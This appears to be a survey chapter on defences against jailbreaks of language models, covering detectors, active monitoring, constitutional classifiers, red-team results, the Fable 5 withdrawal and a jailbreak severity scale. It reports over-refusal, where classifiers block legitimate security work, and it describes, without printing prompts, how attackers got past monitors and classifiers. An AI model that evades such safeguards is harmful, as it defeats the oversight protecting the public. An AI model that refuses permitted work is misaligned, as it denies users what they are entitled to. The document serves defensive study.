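A detector's false positive rate can also change when the detector is used on new traffic. A detector gives each prompt a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which a prompt counts as a jailbreak. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set the thresholds on curated instructions to give a 5% false positive rate. On prompts from real users, one detector's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on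 one model the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

The same detector still caught most copied prompts after this correction. At the corrected threshold, it caught between 72.5% and 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet, although that sample had only 80 prompts. It missed nearly all of some machine-generated kinds. Piet and colleagues avoided the worst of the threshold problem because their harmless prompts came from real users, but another service would still have to choose its threshold using its own traffic.

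### Active monitoring

Self-training can't be relied on to catch a template unlike anything the detector knows. Active monitoring looks for something that doesn't depend on wording: a universal jailbreak gets harmful answers to many different requests. The check has three stages:

1. A moderation tool reads the model's reply to the user. If the reply is harmless, the check stops there, which spares the cost of testing most prompts.
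2. A language model separates the suspected template from the payload.
3. A test system joins the template to ten known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a separate small model. The moderation tool then labels the replies.

If $e$ is the template and $q_1,\dots,q_{10}$ are the test requests, the template's score is

$$s(e) = \text{number of different kinds of harm in the replies to } e \mid q_1,\ \dots,\ e \mid q_{10}$$

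The score is the number of different kinds of harm in the replies, and a score of five or more counts as a jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful replies excludes prompts written for a single purpose. For example, when the test system replaces the request in a long violent story, the model may ignore the new request and continue the story. All ten replies could then be violent, but the score would be one. A universal template would produce a different kind of harm for each request. A template scores below five if the model refuses most of the requests.

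At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply. The false negative rate was therefore 4.1%, as the abstract says, though the introduction calls this the true positive rate, apparently by mistake. Active monitoring caught 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks, including those that failed. Missing failed attempts matters less, since the user got no harmful reply, but a provider might still want to know who made them.

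The detector's advantage appeared with attacks that were not in the dataset. To create these attacks, Piet and colleagues combined 50 harmful requests with jailbreak text found by AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for such text automatically.

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These percentages cover only prompts that drew harmful replies. Active monitoring still missed about half of the AutoDAN prompts. The researchers traced the misses to the second stage, where the language model had trouble telling where a template began and ended when part of it was nonsense.

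False alarms had two main causes. The moderation tool sometimes flagged innocent text for words such as "wound", and the small test model sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak. The test model could also cause the detector to miss templates, because some were so long that they nearly filled the space it had for text and it produced little or no reply. A provider would presumably get more relevant results by testing templates on the model it runs, though this would cost more.

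Blocking prompts automatically with both methods has little benefit over using the self-trained detector alone. Together they caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at a 1.1% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% at 1% for the detector alone. In the example of a million prompts, this means roughly one more jailbreak caught and 1,000 more false alarms. Active monitoring makes more sense as a way to find new templates for analysts. It found 75% of the harmful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, and an analyst who confirms one can add it to the detector's training data. The first person to use the template will already have an answer by then, but the retrained detector may stop people who copy it.

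### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found that one example can be enough to train a detector if a language model writes more like it. Their method starts with a jailbreak that a provider has confirmed as successful. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes similar ones for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. The researchers call this proliferation. They then train a classifier on the results and on ordinary prompts that it should let through.

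The researchers tested this on six types of jailbreak and three language models, each protected by a classifier that reads the prompt. After seeing one example of each type, the best version of the method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions it had not seen. This version refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

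Most of the benefit depended on the generated examples. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets of tests. With the full set of generated examples, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. These worked well on the original types of attack but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. Exact matching is still useful against letter-for-letter copies, but the trained classifier is better suited to copies that people have edited.

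A self-trained detector learns only from what it already recognises, while rapid response starts from a jailbreak found by other means, perhaps a user's report, a paid search for flaws or a system such as active monitoring. The experiment assumed that the provider could identify successful jailbreaks after the answers had gone out. This is the hardest part, and the results cover only what happens after it.

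The method also allows some early attempts to succeed. Peng and colleagues consider this reasonable when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, but not when one answer could be disastrous. Speed also matters because people can copy successful attacks quickly, as players did in the Tensor Trust game.

### Faster updates since 2025

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese technology company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells. When staff confirm a new kind of jailbreak, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, and the updated classifier is ready in 16 to 24 hours. The paper reports that each update takes about two hours of human work, down from 40 to 90 hours under the old process, and that in two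 months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

Half of those 4,000 examples are harmless. For a new style of jailbreak, the system rewrites ordinary requests in the same style, so the classifier learns that the style alone isn't a reason to block someone. This should help prevent blanket refusals like those of GPT-3.5 in late 2023.

Sangfor produced these figures itself and measured from when staff confirmed a threat, not from when somebody first used it. The threats also included new kinds of harmful content unrelated to templates, such as help with gambling. Still, the system handled real traffic, which JailbreaksOverTime only imitated.

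Other systems are designed to detect unfamiliar prompts without waiting for staff. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of them after the researchers disguised them in three different ways. Their system measures how far a prompt lies from its training data and updates itself when the distance is large. It typically reached its best performance against a new attack after two updates. However, a harmless prompt can also be unfamiliar, and Ming and colleagues point out that harmful content in ordinary wording may never trigger an update.

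*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a growing library of known jailbreaks and compares each new prompt with the closest matches. If a prompt gets past this check but a second check catches the answer, the system proposes adding the prompt to the library. Starting with an empty library, it caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0% after about 90 hostile prompts. With a full library, it caught every prompt built on two fixed templates that had circulated since 2023.

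Llama Guard 4 caught only 49.0% and 64.8% of the prompts built on those same templates, even though it also checked the answers. Meta's smaller PromptGuard, which is designed specifically to detect jailbreaks, caught them all. A general classifier for harmful content evidently doesn't always recognise even a famous template, so a provider may need a detector trained for that job. The comparison is less informative about false alarms, because Chang and colleagues used 1,000 harmless prompts that ChatGPT had written for the test, and real users' prompts are less tidy.

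A provider would also like to know when its detector has started to fail. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed an alarm for this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. It monitors a sequence of attack prompts and goes off when the most recent ones don't fit any known type of attack. In the version they analysed, the previous type stops affecting the result after only 12 new prompts, but this version detected only 45.8% of the unfamiliar types. A version that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Both assume that the attack prompts arrive as a separate stream. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, as in the earlier example, the provider would still have to detect the jailbreaks before it could use the alarm.

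Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, instead monitored a classifier's scores for changes in their overall pattern. The alarm worked in 86.8% of 800 tests. But each test switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far bigger change than a new template would cause on a busy service. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the operator recalibrated the alarm on that traffic.

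### Old prompts, single messages and attackers who don't adapt

The data in JailbreaksOverTime ends in December 2023. Its most important finding is that self-training worked because universal templates changed slowly that year. If people now have to replace their templates as often as forum users complain they do, the new ones may differ more from the old, and a detector that learns from its own labels would lose accuracy before other detectors. Even without updates, though, a detector can keep catching old prompts that are still in circulation. Nobody has published a comparable test on recent traffic.

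Piet and colleagues also limited the study to human-written universal jailbreaks that fit in a single message. The study didn't cover requests spread across several messages or pretexts like the DDoS operator's.

The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Leong gives some evidence of what can happen when they do. A second classifier, used to check the first, flagged 37 of 49 machine-generated attacks that had fooled the first. When an attack program had access to the internals of both classifiers and targeted both, it got past them on 11 of 20 prompts. The two tests used different models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The second attack is also far beyond the ability of someone who copies prompts from a forum. In the same study, ordinary template jailbreaks got past the trained classifiers only 1% of the time.

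The assumption is therefore reasonable for people who only paste templates. It is weaker for people who write them, because one writer who finds a version that works can post it for everyone else to copy. The closest test of this is the altered attacks in the rapid response experiment, where the defence lost much of its advantage but still cut the success rate more than 15-fold. However, the researchers chose those alterations in advance, while a real template writer could keep changing the template after seeing which versions the updated detector blocked.

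## Classifiers that check prompts and answers

Someone who rewrites a template to get past a detector still wants the same forbidden answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around that fact. Its classifiers check the prompt and the answer for forbidden subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), whereas a detector trained on known templates checks for familiar wording.

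Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because it worries about an untrained person following a model's instructions through a long technical process. That person can't check the answers, so they need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question that comes up. Sharma and colleagues therefore call a jailbreak universal only if it works on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

### From written rules to training examples

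The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, that sets out harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical-weapons version, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. Without the harmless categories, the classifiers would refuse far too many ordinary chemistry questions.

Language models turn the rules into training data:

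1. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions in every category.
2. It then writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and puts them into known types of jailbreak.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including templates for other models to fill in.
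5. The researchers add ordinary questions and answers from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

The third step does the most to separate the payload from the template. Piet and colleagues gave every template a different request so that their detector would learn the templates. Anthropic did roughly the reverse, presenting the same forbidden subjects in many forms. It also altered harmless examples in the same ways, so an odd format alone was a poor sign of a harmful request. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating the data again.

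### Checking the prompt and the answer

The original system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The first reads the whole prompt before the main model answers. The second reads only the answer, while the main model is still generating it.

After each token (a word or piece of a word), the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. To train it, the researchers minimised

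$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

where $t_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of an answer that is $T$ tokens long, and $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The sum penalises bad estimates at every point in the answer, so the classifier learns to raise the alarm early. The first term keeps it good at predicting ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Since the system can't take back words the user has already seen, the later stages of training use the highest estimate so far in place of the current one.

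Now suppose two people paste different templates, $e_1$ and $e_2$, with the same payload $p$:

$$e_1\mid p\;\to\;a_1 \qquad\qquad e_2\mid p\;\to\;a_2$$

The two prompts may have nothing in common except the payload $p$. But if both jailbreaks work, the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ both contain the information that $p$ asked for. A classifier that recognises this information can stop both answers, even if one of the templates is only an hour old. A classifier that checks prompts can look for $p$ itself, but this is harder because it has to find $p$ inside the template.

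The same design leaves gaps that a template detector could fill. These classifiers don't flag a famous jailbreak when the person pasting it only asks the model to add two numbers, so the provider doesn't learn who is pasting jailbreaks. They also don't flag a request for a fraudulent email, since the rules cover only weapons.

### Two systems and two tests

The paper is known for two results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and very few extra refusals. They come from different systems.

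Human attackers tested a prototype that Anthropic had tuned to block as much as possible. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automatic grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards.

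None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Attackers had some help that a real criminal wouldn't get. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and let them try again. But they could collect a payment for an answer with half the full detail, so they had little reason to push further. Many of the best scores also came from weaknesses in the automatic grader, so the scores overstate how useful the answers were.

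Some participants tried role-play templates like the ones Shen and colleagues had collected. None of the successful attacks used an established universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no success rate for those jailbreaks, and a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic would be expected to block a well-known template.

A software error sent users up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak at first.

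Sharma and colleagues also estimate how likely an attacker with partial success is to get detailed answers for every step of a process. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of success on all $N$ steps is $0.6^N$, which is about 0.6% for ten steps. Assuming independence understates the attacker's chances, because an attacker whose method works on one question is more likely to succeed on the next.

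The second system needed less computing power and was much less strict. Anthropic trained its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The researchers tested the system with 5,681 jailbreak prompts for ten questions, built with techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. A jailbreak counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, included at least two harmful topics and, in the grader's judgement, answered the original question.

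The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%, and no single way of altering a prompt got answers to all ten questions. The 86% figure is high partly because the researchers had excluded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so it doesn't measure how often a prompt copied from a forum would have worked.

In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

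A smaller comparison separates the layers, using a random tenth of the prompts from the human test:

| Protection | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training or classifiers | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and the prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. Safety training had little effect on these prompts. The answer classifier stopped about three-quarters of the jailbreaks that had passed the prompt classifier, so the two classifiers often failed on different prompts.

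### A successor that reads both together

Classifiers that check prompts and answers separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. These methods also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with another. Because the two drops differed so much, the researchers worried that someone could find a method that did less damage.

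Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often as in the old one. A weakness counted as serious if it let attackers get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Some other systems hide the prompt from the classifier, but Anthropic's results favour showing it both the prompt and the answer.

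The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers next added a cheap first check. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the expensive one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $r$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1+r\,c_2$$

In the initial version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. With $c_2=1$, the average compute is $0.33+0.10=0.43$. Most of that comes from the first classifier because it checks all traffic.

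So they made the first check almost free. A linear probe reads the numbers that the main model has already computed while writing, and turns them into a probability of harm:

$$p=\sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculated that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic reaching the second check, the average computation falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

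To keep the probe from interrupting harmless answers over a single suspicious word, the researchers trained it on readings averaged over 16 tokens. They also gave most weight in training to the points where the probe rated harm most likely. Harmful answers often start harmlessly, and this weighting lets the probe rate the opening as harmless until harmful content appears. When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's.

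The researchers compared all four designs:

| System | Computing cost, old system = 100 | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

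The clearest improvement is in compute. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. If the old system added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%, which would make it practical to run on everything.

The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But their table lists 0.073% for the older design, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is only 500 refusals in a million queries, and some of those refusals were presumably justified.

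The final system is probably more robust than the old one, but attackers found too few weaknesses in it to show by how much. They spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. None found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But at the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up an average of only 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of one or none if discoveries are treated as random events. The payments and questions also changed between tests, which makes the two systems harder to compare.

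Experts can still beat defences like these. Some red-teamers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Known jailbreaks on current models

Published tests of newer models mix several kinds of attack, and only some resemble a person pasting an old prompt. The closest example is in OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes retesting historical jailbreaks on the model with its safeguards on. The retests showed no material decline in protection, and previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploit on a benchmark for attack code. The card gives no success rate for these tests and doesn't report copied public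 prompts separately.

It does give rates for "known jailbreaks", the fixed set of hostile prompts that Astra resisted far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off. The name is misleading for this purpose, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that the company hadn't used in training Astra. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused, including two cheaper models released later that month:

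| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Models in the same family can differ greatly in how often they refuse. Luna failed to refuse 26.2% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with 2.7% for Astra. If the best model refuses, a user could try a cheaper one, although its help would presumably be less useful. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

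OpenAI also used classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model's system card, OpenAI estimates that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safeguards also interfered with harmless use, so OpenAI let users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

The best evidence on old-style prompts for Anthropic's models is the automated test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in which fixed templates almost never worked. Together with OpenAI's retests, it suggests that pasting an old template into a leading model now rarely gets help with the most dangerous subjects. The test is much weaker evidence about how well new attacks work.

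The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests since November 2023, describes safeguards that are improving but that experts can still beat. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, though finding them took longer as safeguards improved. They later found one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

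Astra did better against outside testers. Four private companies could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak had to get forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them before release.

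A test of a newer model shows why providers keep the classifiers even when the model itself refuses well. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with its biology classifiers switched off. This variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, although an equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. Something in the development of GPT-6.2 had weakened the model's own refusals, but users of the full system would not have noticed, because every variant with production safeguards refused all the requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

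### Holding back new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic, which he leads, had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the broader aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep pace with development. People can still use models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers block several categories of request.

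Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the model by six weeks, which gives researchers time to develop new protections. The company could extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. He still thinks halting all AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

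The pause can make sense even for a company whose classifiers let so little through, because the acceptable number of failures depends on how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. If a new model's forbidden answers could do ten times as much damage, its filters would have to let through a tenth as many to keep the risk the same. The published classifier results also come from weapons subjects, where the rules can often separate harmful questions from harmless ones. In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender may need the same answer, so a stricter filter blocks more legitimate work.

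Nothing in the announcement suggests that copied templates had started working again. Holding back a finished model normally costs money, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than a statement alone. The cost is less clear here, though, because Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

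## Claude Fable 5 and a scale for how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had just released. The US government had learned of a jailbreak of one of them, Claude Fable 5, and officials and the company disagreed about how serious it was. There was no agreed standard for judging this. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, on which even a template that anyone can find may rate zero.

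### Withdrawn after three days

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

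The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), records that Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's published timeline doesn't mention this.

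Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results hold, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little extra capability. But Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted those models, and a model can find a flaw more easily if it is told where to look.

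The company trained a new classifier anyway and reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of a more dangerous model. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because people use "jailbroken" for anything from one borderline answer to the loss of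 nearly every safeguard.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 before its release, and that the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks.

### Four kinds of request

After the redeployment Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
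|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, malware, phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
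| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow |

Both DDoS requests described earlier, from the state-backed group and from the man who claimed to be testing his home network, fall in the first row. Even if the man's story were true, his request would still be blocked under the second row. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing even when it is legitimate, because the model can't verify that a user has permission.

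Phishing is harder to place. Sending someone a malicious attachment is prohibited, but fraud without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets are outside the scope of these classifiers. The COINBAIT kit collected passwords and recovery phrases through fake web pages. Much of it therefore seems out of scope, but Anthropic lists the theft of login details as high-risk dual use. Other classifiers cover some of the excluded activities, but Anthropic doesn't specify which. Someone who reuses a template may therefore face different defences when asking for a DDoS tool than when asking for a scam.

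### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 95 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. With a wide margin, they block 99 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The wider margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 1,200 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be justified if each of those four requests could lead to a serious attack, but it would be very hard to justify if the user could have got the same help from a search engine.

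The margin also limits what small jailbreaks can reach. A prompt that only just gets past the classifiers reaches material Anthropic blocked as a precaution, such as routine vulnerability finding, but not the help Anthropic most wants to withhold. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, in this minor group.

The safety margin also affects honest users, especially security workers. Fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions triggered the switch to a weaker model, and The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. However, an average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often the switch affects someone who works on security all day. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn warned at launch that the model might turn away some legitimate security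 work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how its author's search for recent research on jailbreaks triggered Fable 5's classifier, and the conversation moved to Opus 4.8.

Because of that switch, people using Anthropic's apps still get an answer from a capable model, along with a notice explaining the change. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal by default, unless they have set up a fallback. In the system card published with the model, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted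 to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still blocked looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from because they lack the source. Fable 5.1, released in September, follows the same rule. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Anthropic attributed this partly to the rule change, so the classifiers didn't necessarily become 60% better at judging requests.

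### Access for verified professionals

Blocking honest penetration testers makes sense only while Anthropic can't tell them from attackers. To tell them apart, Anthropic checks people before they start, instead of asking a model to judge their claims during a conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access to the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models since October.

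The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported vulnerabilities. An individual can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, but only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as testing accreditations or credits for vulnerabilities they have reported. Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems like power grids, and the US government takes part in reviewing applications for it.

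None of this would have helped the DDoS operator, because Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every level and individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. That rule also excludes honest freelance testers who apply alone. Approved firms may also have to wait, since high demand has pushed reviews past their two-week target.

Verification confirms a user's identity, but not their permission to attack a particular system at a particular time. In-house test teams must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but this is still only a promise. Anthropic therefore also keeps data from enrolled users to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. Criminals who buy stolen accounts would presumably pay more for one with fewer restrictions, which is a good reason for the programme's rules on login security and short-lived access keys.

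Anthropic can also give people a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. If a product gives users no way to prompt the model, they also can't paste in a jailbreak template.

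### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make a model immune to jailbreaks. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber notes. Developers and governments therefore need some way to decide which jailbreaks matter. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

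- **Capability gain** ($G$) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It runs from 0 to 4, and the top score requires expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** ($B$) is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** ($W$) is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
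- **Discoverability** ($D$) is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks.

The scores are not simply four equal contributions, because a zero for capability gain ends the calculation:

$$\text{initial rating}=\begin{cases}\text{CJS-0} & \text{if } G=0\\ \text{level for } (G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G>0\end{cases}$$

Reviewers can raise the initial rating but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, had no quick fix, or became more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

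### One template, two models

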